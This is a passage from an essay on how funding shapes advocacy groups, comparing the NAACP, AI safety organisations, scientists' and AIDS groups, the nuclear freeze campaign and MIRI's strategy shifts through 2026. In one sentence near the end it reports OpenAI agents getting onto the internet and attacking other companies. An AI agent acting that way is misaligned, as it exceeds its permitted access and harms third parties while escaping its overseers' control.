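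Francis has the better evidence about the missing campaign against lynching, since neither Johnson's advice nor White's letters suggest that the NAACP wanted to leave it out. Houston's later choice of education over transport looks more like a sensible response to a small budget. It is also hard to know what the NAACP gave up, because no foundation, and no donor of $1,000 or more, had supported it before the Garland Fund. Without the grant, it might have had little money for either cause. Francis accepts that it kept lobbying Congress about lynching, though with far fewer resources. The victory in *Brown* does not settle whether the funder imposed the agenda, because an imposed agenda can still do a great deal of good.

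### Drift, capture or a change of mind

An organisation's work can change through mission drift, movement capture or a reasoned change of strategy. Mission drift happens gradually, often without anyone deciding on it. In movement capture, a funder or an ally with other aims redirects the agenda. In a reasoned change of strategy, the leaders keep the goal but change the means because they have learned something. Outsiders can look for different signs of each.

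| | Mission drift | Movement capture | Reasoned change of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision | nobody can say when it happened | it follows a funder's new priorities, or a funder rewrites the proposal | leaders announce it on a particular date |
| The reasons given | staff say they have always done this kind of work | leaders say one thing in public and another in private | leaders point to evidence about the goal that critics can check |
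| The money | whatever is easiest to fund grows | the grant depends on the new agenda | leaders make the change even if it costs them donors |
| The old work | it shrinks without anybody ending it | leaders still want to do it but cannot pay for it | leaders explain why they stopped, or who will do it instead |

None of these signs is conclusive. Leaders who give good reasons for doing what a donor wants may be rationalising, or the donor may have persuaded them with a good argument. If the argument would have persuaded them without the money, the donor hasn't captured them. Outsiders usually can't tell whether it would have unless the letters survive, as they do for the NAACP.

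A grant for one activity doesn't always draw an organisation away from others. Witt makes this point about American tax law, which some scholars think has pushed movements towards litigation by making it cheaper. He compares a movement to a cook with a recipe for pie crust. If flour becomes cheaper, the cook will make more pie rather than put more flour in each crust. Similarly, a research non-profit that thinks research works best alongside outreach could use a research grant to free other money for outreach. It can do so only if it has other money and its leaders agree on how to combine the two. Where they disagree, Witt accepts that a subsidy for one activity may help one faction against another.

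### Who pays for AI safety

Much of AI safety has few funders and unstable finances, which are Francis's conditions for capture. The most prominent funder is Coefficient Giving, which granted Redwood Research $36 million, whereas PauseAI spent under $600,000 in its first three years on work in more than 15 countries. Coefficient also funds some communication, including Transformer. HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2026) describes mainstream American foundations as favouring technical expertise and persuading elites over "fostering mass engagement".

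It is harder to find out what Coefficient declines to fund. Foundations publish the grants they make but seldom the applications they reject, so a missing grant may mean that nobody applied. In one documented case, the Center for AI Policy failed to get money from the traditional donors. The donors may have disliked its lobbying or thought other groups would do more good.

The grant to Redwood looks more like channelling than capture, because Redwood was already a research organisation and did not have to be redirected. But if donors fund laboratories and not campaigns, the field will come to consist mostly of laboratories, and newcomers may assume this reflects a considered judgement about what works.

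The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a harder case. If Amy Kremer is right, Dustin Moskovitz had given CAIS nothing for several years by 2026, when it lent money to Humans First and backed Team Human's petition. Losing a cautious donor may have left CAIS freer to campaign, the donor may have left because CAIS was becoming more political, or the two events may be unrelated. Timing alone can't show which, and Kremer's account doesn't include either side's reasons.

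PauseAI was in the position that Francis considers most dangerous. In 2026 its leaders warned that their money would last only until October, and a group about to close is badly placed to argue with whoever offers to rescue it. PauseAI's largest single funder, the Future of Life Institute, had itself called for a pause, so it had little reason to push the group towards a different demand. But funders change their minds, as the Garland Fund did when it gave up its founder's rule within seven years.

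PauseAI's leaders are willing to give up the pause for a better way to reach their goal. That is reasonable, but it makes it harder to tell whether a donor has captured the organisation. If a new donor rescued PauseAI and it then dropped the pause for a milder demand, the leaders could say they had found a better approach. They could guard against suspicion of capture by stating beforehand what evidence would make them switch.

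If PauseAI had to let its central staff go, it would probably survive, because its local chapters seem to run largely by themselves. The Knoxville group survived in the same way, but its volunteers could not start new campaigns without staff. PauseAI's leaders want to be ready for sudden opportunities that require such campaigns.

### Drift towards research, publicity or industry

A campaign group can drift towards research just as easily as a laboratory can become a campaign group, though people who worry about mission drift in AI safety often have the laboratory in mind. Reports are easier to produce than a national network of volunteers, and foundations that favour expertise are more likely to fund them. An outsider could check whether the group is hiring analysts while training fewer volunteers, and whether anybody decided to make that change.

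A laboratory drifts towards publicity when attention becomes its measure of success. Staff can count a video's views within a day but may wait years to learn whether an alignment method works. The clearest sign of drift would be that the laboratory's most knowledgeable staff spend less and less time on research. CAIS published a test and backed a petition within weeks of each other, but that is not enough to show drift. MIRI published its reasons for moving into outreach, which is at least one sign that the change was deliberate.

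Drift towards industry can happen without any grant. METR refuses industry donations, which closes the route that Francis describes, but it still needs access, and its staff have admitted that this affects its judgement. Careers matter as well. Michels's followers thought leaders became cautious partly for the sake of jobs outside the organisation, and AI companies are an obvious place for an evaluator to work next. Signs of drift would include milder wording about companies that grant access and a habit of choosing questions that companies are happy to have answered. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over its warning threshold is evidence against such drift.

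The terms of a grant can reduce these risks. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, favoured grants that Black organisations could spend independently and despised those that required "cooperation" with a white foundation's board. An AI safety group could ask for unrestricted money and publish any conditions attached to its other grants. It could also seek thousands of small donors, none of whom could dictate its agenda. But it would have to keep their attention, and alarming appeals might do that better than careful research, so the group could drift towards publicity.

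## Scientists' and patients' groups that added or dropped public campaigning

Groups of scientists and patients have also had to choose between research and campaigning, and some changed course. The Federation of American Scientists switched from mass campaigning to expert lobbying. The Union of Concerned Scientists began as a campus protest and grew into a mass-membership organisation. A dozen AIDS activists in New York left a protest group to concentrate on research policy. The nuclear freeze campaign began with one researcher's proposal and drew up to a million people to a street protest.

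### The Federation of American Scientists

After the Second World War, Congress considered the May-Johnson bill, which provided for military oversight of nuclear policy. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how scientists became political activists in the debate that followed. Veterans of the atomic bomb project founded the Federation of American Scientists in late 1945, and early the next year it opened a Washington office to coordinate local groups that had formed at universities and laboratories. The Federation says its original aims were to secure a law keeping atomic energy under civilian control, promote international cooperation, and educate the public.

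Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and put a civilian commission in charge. In *Our History*, the Federation describes its role as instrumental, but the encyclopaedia article *Federation of American Scientists* calls its influence hard to assess. The scientists had an unusual advantage because the public had just learned what they had built. They did not get international control of atomic energy, and an arms race followed.

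The Federation had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, about 2,000 around 1960 and 1,000 by 1970, when two of its roughly 30 local chapters from the 1950s were left. Winning the fight over civilian control may have made membership seem less urgent, but the political climate also turned against the group. Moore's *Disrupting Science* (2007) describes how federal loyalty investigations made many scientists wary of taking positions that might look political. So the decline doesn't show that scientists' campaigns always fade.

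Jeremy Stone, a mathematician, took over the Federation in 1970, when its yearly budget was $7,000. According to Valley News, he was its first full-time employee in more than 20 years. He worked from a one-room office, where he wrote petitions and testimony and recruited famous scientists to sign them. In the Federation's *Public Interest Report* (2016), he recalled critics whispering that it was just "Jeremy and a telephone", and admitted that he worked this way for the next 30 years. The Federation could evidently attract members without asking them to march, since membership rose by 450% between 1970 and 1974. That would mean about 5,500 people if it started from 1,000.

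The Federation's obituary *Jeremy J. Stone* (2017) says that Stone and his scientific colleagues did much to shape the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Stone's own organisation wrote the obituary, and the two governments had their own reasons to sign. But the method was certainly inexpensive, and the Center for AI Safety used much the same one for its 2023 statement on extinction risk. A group that works this way depends on other people's reputations, which it could easily damage.

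### The Union of Concerned Scientists

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), one of the Federation's last two chapters, became independent in 1970 and went in the opposite direction. It began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where student protests against the Vietnam War had moved some professors to act. On 4 March 1969 they held a campus-wide meeting and declared that the misuse of science threatened "the existence of mankind", according to Physics Today's *In profile* (2009). Other professors ignored the event and worked as usual. The founders wanted researchers to turn from military technology to environmental and social problems.

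UCS soon became known for technical criticism. It opposed the Nixon administration's plans for missile defence and then examined the emergency systems meant to cool a nuclear reactor if its normal cooling fails. The Union's *Organized a Groundbreaking Mobilization of Scientists* says that the group provided independent expertise at national hearings, which led to widespread concern about nuclear safety. Only people with technical training could have done this outreach, so it doesn't count purely as research or as campaigning.

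The physicists Frank von Hippel and Joel Primack, who studied such cases at the time, concluded in *Science* (1972) that a few scientists could be surprisingly effective if they were persistent and skilful and circumstances were favourable. Their later book, *Advice and Dissent*, explains how much depended on circumstances. Bo Lundberg and others had criticised supersonic airliners for years with little effect. Then the environmental movement of the late 1960s took up the issue and found that the critics had already documented it. Biologists who objected to spraying defoliants in Vietnam were also ignored for several years, until the public turned against American policy there.

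In both examples the technical work came first, and public anger later made it effective. The scientists did not have to build the public movement themselves. These examples support doing research before a movement exists, but they also suggest that good research can go unused for years without one.

UCS eventually built a large following of its own. It opened a Washington office, and it says it rallied 100,000 students for teach-ins on nuclear war. By 2009 it had 80,000 members, 130 staff and a budget of almost $20 million. The budget had tripled over a decade in which UCS repeatedly accused the Bush administration of politicising science, so confrontation evidently didn't stop it from raising money.

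Its effect on the group's expert standing is less clear. John Marburger, President Bush's science adviser, called many of UCS's statements "perverse oversimplifications" and doubted that an advocacy organisation could be entirely based on science. He was a frequent target of UCS and so not neutral, but Physics Today reports that some scientists also rejected the group's claim to be the conscience of their profession. Klinger's *UCS Marks 20 Years As Advocate For The Wise Use Of Technology* reports that when UCS turned from weapons to global warming around its twentieth anniversary, fellow activists said it had a short attention span and followed fashion. They also envied its political influence. UCS replied that it had always meant to work on a range of issues and that global warming was not a passing fashion.

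### Why scientists set up separate groups

The founders of UCS started a new group rather than work through the professional societies they already belonged to. Activist scientists usually did this, and the sociologist Kelly Moore explains why in *Organizing Integrity* (1996). A society of physicists included both people who designed weapons and people who wanted them abolished. If it took a side, its members might split, and outsiders might stop believing that it spoke for physics. A separate public-interest group let some scientists use their expertise politically while the society stayed united and kept its credibility.

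Moore had already studied three such groups, including UCS, in a doctoral dissertation, *Doing good while doing science* (Moore 1993). It traces them to scientists whose political commitments clashed with the demand that science be neutral, at a time when protesters were accusing science of making war possible. Whether a group survived depended heavily on what its founders decided about its goals, membership and division of labour within months of starting it. The groups that lasted built regular exchanges with other people and organisations.

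The thesis supports separating research from campaigning, but part of it does not apply to AI safety. A professional society has to keep members who disagree about politics, whereas a laboratory chooses its staff. METR could call for a pause without splitting if everyone on its staff wanted one, though it would still risk its credibility with outsiders. The finding about early decisions is more practical, because a laboratory considering a campaign arm can settle who does what before its first campaign.

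Separate groups may also have protected scientists less than their founders hoped. In *Disrupting Science*, Moore argues that scientists' political organising between 1945 and 1975 helped weaken their authority in public life, even as scientific claims became more important in political debates. Other causes included pollution, fallout from nuclear tests and the harm done by the drug thalidomide. If Moore is right, a scientific society that stays out of politics can still lose authority because of what the profession's activists do.

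### The Treatment Action Group

The AIDS activists started without scientific credentials. ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, was a protest movement, and its New York chapter had a Treatment and Data Committee whose members taught themselves medical research. Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) describes how an activist might start with one drug trial that patients had been asked to join, then learn how the drug worked, and then how the government tested and approved drugs. Brenda Lein, an activist in San Francisco, went home from her first meeting with a foot-high stack of papers and read it about ten times before it made sense.

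Once activists could discuss the science, researchers felt bound by their professional norms to answer the arguments on their merits. Dr Louis Lasagna, who chaired a government committee on drug approval, remembered about 50 activists arriving at a 1989 hearing and dangling their watches to show that time was running out. He thought they must have read everything he had ever written.

The activists had bargaining power as well as knowledge. They argued that if a trial was the only way to get a promising drug, desperate patients would join it and then break its rules, which would spoil the data. They proposed that, during the trial, patients who could not take part should also be given the drug, an arrangement called parallel track. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research programme, adopted the idea in 1989.

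Protests continued during these discussions. In May 1990 a thousand people demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, and police arrested 82 of them. The activists wanted seats on the committees that decided which AIDS drugs to test. Some already knew Fauci well enough that one suggested warning him about the protest over dinner. After a year of campaigning, Fauci opened the committees' meetings and gave seats to 22 community representatives. According to one account that Epstein cites, he wanted them to tone down their rhetoric in return.

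It then became harder for the same people to both work with officials and protest. The committee's leading members understood far more of the science than most of ACT UP, and they had access to officials that others lacked. Women in the movement had staged a sit-in to get the kind of meeting the men now held routinely. Some of these women proposed a six-month halt to all meetings with officials. In January 1992 about a dozen members of the committee left and founded the Treatment Action Group (TAG).

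TAG kept protesting at first. Five days after the split, according to its chronology, *TAG at Ten*, eight members chained themselves to trucks outside a drug company over the price of one of its products. But such actions were losing their effect, according to *Homing in on Basic Research* (Harrington, 2002). Mark Harrington, one of TAG's founders, and Gregg Gonsalves gathered information on every AIDS research grant the NIH had made. They found that 18 institutes were spending almost $800 million a year with nobody in charge overall. Their report, published that July, proposed a stronger central office to plan and budget the work.

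TAG spent the autumn meeting NIH officials and congressional staff, although most of the institutes' directors opposed the plan. President Clinton signed its recommendations into law in June 1993, according to Walsh and Harrington's *TAG at 30*. The government's actions matched TAG's requests more closely than they matched those of any of the other three groups. It is harder to credit TAG with the two-thirds fall in AIDS deaths after 1996, since companies were developing the new drugs before TAG existed.

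TAG's success doesn't show that a research group can do without a movement, because its founders left ACT UP with a reputation they had earned there and the committee seats that demonstrators had helped to win. ACT UP was weaker without them, and according to a review in Schneps Media, the historian Sarah Schulman sees the split as an early sign of its decline. But infighting and the deaths of many members had already damaged it.

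Epstein also describes a loss of accountability, as the activists who dealt with officials had less and less contact with the patients they spoke for. Critics complained that TAG was invitation-only. TAG accepted a small donation from Burroughs Wellcome, which made the AIDS drug AZT, and arranged a $1 million grant from the company for research in the community. TAG member Peter Staley said he would take money "from the devil" to save his friends' lives.

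The activists had gained scientific standing, but they were not right about everything. Many had pressed the government to approve drugs that raised the number of certain immune cells before anyone knew whether those drugs prolonged life. Regulators approved a drug called ddC on this evidence in June 1992, and Harrington later wrote that nothing had shown it to improve health. The following year, a large European trial found that patients who started AZT early had higher cell counts than those who waited but no better survival after three years (92% against 93%). Some American researchers objected that 282 of the 872 patients who were supposed to wait had started AZT early, which could have hidden a benefit. Still, the activists had won influence over a question that experts had not settled.

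### The nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg ran a small research institute on defence and disarmament. In December 1979 she told a meeting of peace groups that their demand for America to stop making nuclear weapons would be far more popular if it applied to the Soviet Union too. In April 1980 the institute and three peace organisations published her proposal that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes a plan to win over peace groups first, then large interest groups and the general public, and to bring the issue into elections only after that.

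Supporters moved faster than the plan called for and put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980, where 59 of 62 towns voted for it. The organisers set up their headquarters in St Louis, far from the east coast peace groups, to keep the campaign respectable. On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people marched in New York, according to the International Disarmament Institute. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. Polls in 1983 found, on average, 72% in favour and 20% against.

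This was still not enough to get a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but only after adding a condition that would cancel the freeze if weapons cuts did not follow within a set time. The resolution was not binding, and later that month the House voted to fund a new nuclear missile, the MX. Members could support the freeze publicly while continuing to fund weapons. Anton Leicht expects legislators to respond in the same way to a popular but vague demand for AI regulation. The Senate rejected its own version of the resolution. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election heavily. Media coverage had already fallen sharply, and in 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, an older disarmament group, to form what became Peace Action.

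The campaign did worry the government. Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, later told Wittner that officials had seen it as a threat to the weapons programme and to Reagan's re-election. McFarlane organised officials from several agencies to speak against the campaign around the country. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start it, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled it. But in April 1982, shortly after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons.

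Wittner concludes that the movement succeeded, because by the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing and deploying new weapons and had cut their arsenals. The sociologist David Meyer, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on the freeze, is more careful. His *Froze and reversed the arms race* (Politics Outdoors, 2026) gives the movement some of the credit but says that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made the agreements possible. The evidence that campaigners changed what Reagan said is fairly good, since his own officials described the pressure. But the treaties came after the campaign had faded, and Gorbachev wanted them. Wittner answers that Gorbachev had listened to Western peace groups, which is true but doesn't show what he would have done if he hadn't.

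Forsberg's reputation as an expert seems to have survived the campaign, because the first Bush administration asked her to advise it on nuclear policy. The campaign's gains lasted less well, as the United States has since withdrawn from the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles.

### What the four have in common

| Group | Change of course | Members and money | Clearest effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|
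| Federation of American Scientists | from local chapters to a small expert lobby | grew quickly from almost nothing | helped to shape the 1972 missile treaty |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | from campus protest to technical criticism, then mass membership | large and lasting growth | raised concern about reactor safety |
| Treatment Action Group | from a protest movement to research policy | stayed small and took some industry money | the 1993 reform of AIDS research |
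| Nuclear freeze | from a research proposal to a mass campaign, then a merger | enormous support that soon faded | changed what Reagan said about nuclear war |

Some groups grew by adding campaigning and others by dropping it, so neither choice reliably brings in members or money. The two small expert groups got the most specific results, a treaty and a law. But TAG had ACT UP behind it, and the missile treaty followed a public argument over missile defence in which UCS also took part. This fits the case for dividing the work among organisations better than the case for research alone.

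Campaigning also damaged experts' standing less than Leicht might expect. Forsberg advised a Republican administration, and Fauci gave committee seats to people who had demonstrated against his agency. The AIDS activists are the closest example of assessors who campaigned and kept their access. But Fauci needed patients to cooperate with his trials, and an AI company does not depend on METR in that way. He was also a public official whom Congress could question, while Anthropic and OpenAI can set the terms of outsiders' access to their models.

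### How far the comparisons reach

These groups are well known because they achieved something or drew enormous crowds. As with the abolition of slavery, the many forgotten campaigns might be less encouraging. Much of the record also comes from the groups themselves, who have good reason to remember their own part as decisive. Four cases can show that an outcome is possible, such as a scientist leading a mass movement and still advising a government, but not how often it happens.

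Even a complete historical record would leave the causes uncertain. The Cold War ended and a new kind of AIDS drug worked, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaigners. Changes inside a group also coincided with changes outside it. Stone revived the Federation just as public opposition to the Vietnam War and concern about the environment were giving scientists a new audience, so a less talented director might also have succeeded.

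Nuclear weapons and AIDS had also killed people before these campaigns began. The people who marched in 1982 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and more than 41,000 Americans died of AIDS in the year that TAG began. People who warn of extinction from AI can point only to much smaller harms, such as the incidents of 2026. AIDS patients also had authority from their own experience. Gonsalves and Harrington wrote that activists' expertise in drug trials came from "lived experience", but admitted that most activists could not claim the same for basic research. AI safety researchers cannot claim lived experience either, so their authority has to rest more on their work.

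The freeze is the closest match for a pause in AI development, since both ask rivals to stop together and are easy to explain. Its supporters never got the freeze, but a treaty that removed a whole class of missiles followed seven years after Forsberg published her proposal. A partial success that takes seven years would probably come too late for people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

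## MIRI's changes of direction from 2000 to 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed direction more often than any of those four groups. Its staff ran public conferences, gave them up to do mathematical research, kept most of their results private, and from 2023 returned to public outreach on a much larger scale. Its leaders usually wrote down their reasons, which makes it possible to ask whether each change was a response to evidence or mission drift, a change that nobody quite decides on.

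### From speeding AI up to making it safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Once Yudkowsky studied how to make such a mind friendly, he decided this assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to the problem now called alignment.

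This was MIRI's sharpest change of direction, since its founders had set out to speed up the AI development that it now wants governments to stop. The change came about because Yudkowsky found what he and MIRI still consider a mistake in his original argument.

From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly tried to attract people who would take the problem seriously. It held the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that began at Stanford in 2006, where scientists, investors and futurists discussed machines overtaking human intelligence. Yudkowsky also wrote a long series of essays on how to reason well. The readers who gathered around them became known as the rationality community, and many later worked on AI safety or funded it. This outreach was aimed more at curious, technically minded people than at voters, and the institute had little research of its own to publicise.

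In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to this among other things in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a post on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had started. He saw little connection between the institute's activities and its goal of making AI safe. He also thought it had few impressive achievements or endorsements and overestimated its staff's rationality. His main technical objection was that it neglected "tool" AI, meaning software that shows a person its answer without acting on it, as a map program suggests a route.

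Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, accepted much of the criticism of its past management but not the argument about tools. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents was real, but it didn't prevent the danger for long. The first chatbots were fairly close to the tools he had in mind, and companies then turned them into agents because agents are more useful.

The institute then handed its outreach to other organisations. A new non-profit, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the training courses in 2012, and Singularity University, a Californian education company, took over the Summit. In January 2013 the institute adopted its present name and announced that it would concentrate on mathematical research. Planning for the Center began before Karnofsky wrote his criticism, so the criticism can't explain the whole change. After these changes, the institute's work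 matched its stated purpose much better.

### Mathematics and secrecy

The new programme, agent foundations, was about how an ideal reasoner should think. Its researchers asked, for example, how a program should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved, or how it could trust a successor cleverer than itself. *Logical Induction* (2016), the group's best-known paper, answered a version of the first question. The group hoped to understand these problems before anyone built a dangerous machine.

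Outside opinion of this work was mixed. The funder Open Philanthropy expressed strong reservations about the research when it made MIRI an early grant. By 2017 Karnofsky, who was then at Open Philanthropy, had become more favourable to MIRI. That year Open Philanthropy made a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher had praised *Logical Induction*. A MIRI employee, speaking personally in the discussion of MIRI (2025), a fundraising appeal, calls agent foundations a "slam dunk" whose ideas became basic to how people in AI safety talk about agency.

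In 2017 MIRI shifted most of its effort to a second line of research that needed much more engineering. Nate Soares, then its director, announced in November 2018 that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them. He feared that publication might help others build superintelligence sooner. If the results were as powerful as MIRI hoped, withholding them was responsible, but it also prevented outside researchers from correcting the work and donors from judging it.

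Two years later Soares wrote that the push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The employee who praised agent foundations still thinks the second programme was the right bet, but says it produced essentially nothing. MIRI's spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was at its largest, to $5.4 million in 2022.

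Few research organisations announce a failure of this size, and MIRI's leaders deserve credit for doing so. The failure is hard to learn much from, though, because so little of the work is public. Outsiders can't tell whether good researchers ran into an extremely hard problem or chose a poor approach.

Yudkowsky drew the gloomier conclusion. On 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

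### The decision to go public

In January 2024, Malo Bourgon, who had recently succeeded Soares as chief executive, explained MIRI's next change of direction in a strategy update. MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, partly because GPT-4 was more capable than some of them had expected. They had also become a little more hopeful about governments, because officials and the public were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI's leaders had thought possible.

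The evidence for the second judgement came from 2023. An article by Yudkowsky was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and, according to Stewart in MIRI's newsletter, led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. In December, Bourgon was one of sixteen people at a Senate forum on AI risk, which Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking each of them for the probability of a doomsday scenario.

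Page views and a senator's question show that people are paying attention, but not that they are willing to halt an industry. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. Anyone who rejects that argument has to offer a better plan, not just point out that treaties are difficult.

One of Bourgon's colleagues dissented in a note published with the update. The colleague thought research was still MIRI's comparative advantage and wanted it to develop stronger technical arguments, backed by experiments if possible, for government advisers and the people who run AI companies. The colleague expected more from a scientific consensus on the risks than from regulation over the next one to three years. A reader of the update feared that MIRI would gain little political influence and put people off technical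 research in the meantime.

The weak point in MIRI's reasoning is the inference that the field would fail because MIRI had. By then, most alignment researchers were experimenting on real language models, which MIRI had done little of. MIRI's leaders argued that this work mostly avoided the core difficulties, but two disappointing programmes at one institute are little evidence for that. By its researchers' own estimate, MIRI probably also had time for another attempt. In an autumn 2023 poll, they gave a median of nine years until human-level AI, and each of MIRI's two research programmes had been its main focus for about four years.

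Even so, the change shows most of the signs of a reasoned decision. The leaders gave a date, stated their evidence, published a dissent and kept the same goal. They also acted without knowing who would fund the new work. At the end of 2024, MIRI wrote that it did not know how many of its alignment research donors would support communications and policy work, and that it might have to cut its plans drastically if they didn't.

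### Speaking bluntly on purpose

*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) set out how MIRI would address the public. MIRI's objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems, worldwide. Gretta Duleba, who managed MIRI's communications, argued that lawmakers normally reach agreement by trading concessions, which would weaken any bill meant to keep humanity alive. She thought they would refuse to compromise only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. In the meantime, MIRI asked governments and companies to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous projects if they later chose to.

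MIRI's main audience was lawmakers and their staff. It also wanted to reach the public, because elected politicians like to please voters, and to keep talking to technical people, because only they could hold its arguments to a high standard. Having a technical audience addresses part of Buck Shlegeris's worry that uninformed audiences harm a speaker's thinking, as long as the technical people keep listening.

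Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and save up credibility. She replied that plenty of organisations already did this, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. MIRI would instead speak candidly, which she said nobody else was doing. She thought its staff might receive fewer invitations, but that it would keep its reputation for honesty. Yudkowsky took the same view before the book came out. "Will some people be turned off? Maybe," he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*.

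Under the strategy, MIRI would also leave protests and grassroots advocacy, which did not suit its strengths, and demonstrations of frightening AI abilities to others. It would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time and energy were already a bottleneck.

The sharpest replies to MIRI concerned its record. One reader complained that MIRI's researchers rarely predict anything that should happen before the catastrophe, so nobody can test their theory while it still matters. Another recalled that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI by hand and had dismissed neural networks, which every leading model now uses. A defender said that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. Somebody pointed out that climate scientists also make forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and would look suspicious if they refused to. MIRI's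 theory ought to allow some intermediate forecasts too.

### What remained of the research

MIRI's agent foundations researchers left in mid-2024 to continue their work elsewhere. MIRI still supported a small amount of alignment research at the end of 2025, and one of its researchers, Max Harms, studies corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. Most of what MIRI now counts as research is about how governments could stop AI development and check that nobody is cheating.

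The technical governance team, which does this work, had two members in early 2024 and hoped to reach five to eight by the end of the year. One of its reports examines how countries could verify an agreement by tracking where AI chips are, making sure nobody uses them for large training runs, and testing what models can do. The team has also drafted a treaty and advised on the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. In late 2025, one of its researchers spoke about verification to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists six new papers for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading conference in the field.

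Another of the team's papers compares four ways the world might respond to advancing AI, and concludes that only a halt avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI's leaders had reached that conclusion before they set up the team. A sceptical official might therefore give more weight to the team's work on chips and verification, because other engineers can check it and it is useful whether or not one supports a halt.

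MIRI now budgets more for outreach than for research. Its central projection for 2026 was $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research (mostly governance) and $2.6 million for running the organisation. It had seven communications staff in December 2025, counting Yudkowsky and Soares. By March, according to MIRI (2026), the communications team had grown from five people to thirteen.

### The book and Congress

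*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025 and reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* put it among the best books of the year. Its endorsers included former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, the actress Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Interviews with its authors have had millions of views. The book cost MIRI far more to produce and promote than it earned, as MIRI had expected.

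MIRI describes journalists' reaction as polarised. *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's critical review in Asterisk, argues that the book mostly retells a story from 2005 to 2008, and that a large field of AI safety researchers has grown up since then, many of whom do not share MIRI's outlook. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the book's argument but call the book the nearest thing to a canonical statement of it. They are not neutral, since they run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. A friendlier reviewer, in *Book Review*, agreed with the book's title if the word "probably" was added.

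In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held the book up at a congressional hearing and recommended it. The next month he mentioned it when announcing a bill to keep AI controllable. Its authors had hoped for events like these, but Sherman had been warning about superintelligent machines since at least 2007. The book gave him something to cite in support of a view he already held, and it is less clear that it changed his mind.

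Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers also briefed Senator Bernie Sanders, who published a video of the meeting and in April hosted an online forum on the existential threat from AI. Sanders told viewers there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate. Members of Congress have told MIRI privately that the book influenced their thinking. MIRI admits it doesn't yet know how much of this will lead to action.

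It is also hard to say which parts of the effort worked. In December 2025, nearly two years after the strategy update, MIRI was still looking to hire someone to measure the effect of different arguments and kinds of communication.

Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's forum name) and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary with a review of the year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, and gave away 1,000 electronic copies. The events they review include the arrival of agents that could do hours of programming, Anthropic's discovery that its Mythos model could hack as well as a national government, and the OpenAI agents that got onto the internet and attacked other companies. These events support the book's claim that developers do not fully control what they build, but they are much weaker evidence for the claim in its title, because the agents were not superintelligent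 and people stopped them.

### Who paid for the new strategy

MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, in December 2025, had a target of $6 million and raised $3.4 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million of this, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched the first $1.6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), 155 of the donors had given before and provided 62% of the money. Enough old supporters had accepted the new strategy to make this the most successful fundraiser in MIRI's history.

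Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, the two gifts came to $16.3 million, about three-fifths of it from Moskovitz. His gift came two years after MIRI announced its change of strategy, so it can't have caused the change. He could have more influence over what MIRI does next, although MIRI has several years' spending in reserve and can refuse a donor more easily than the NAACP could in 1930.

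### Marches, daily news and advertising

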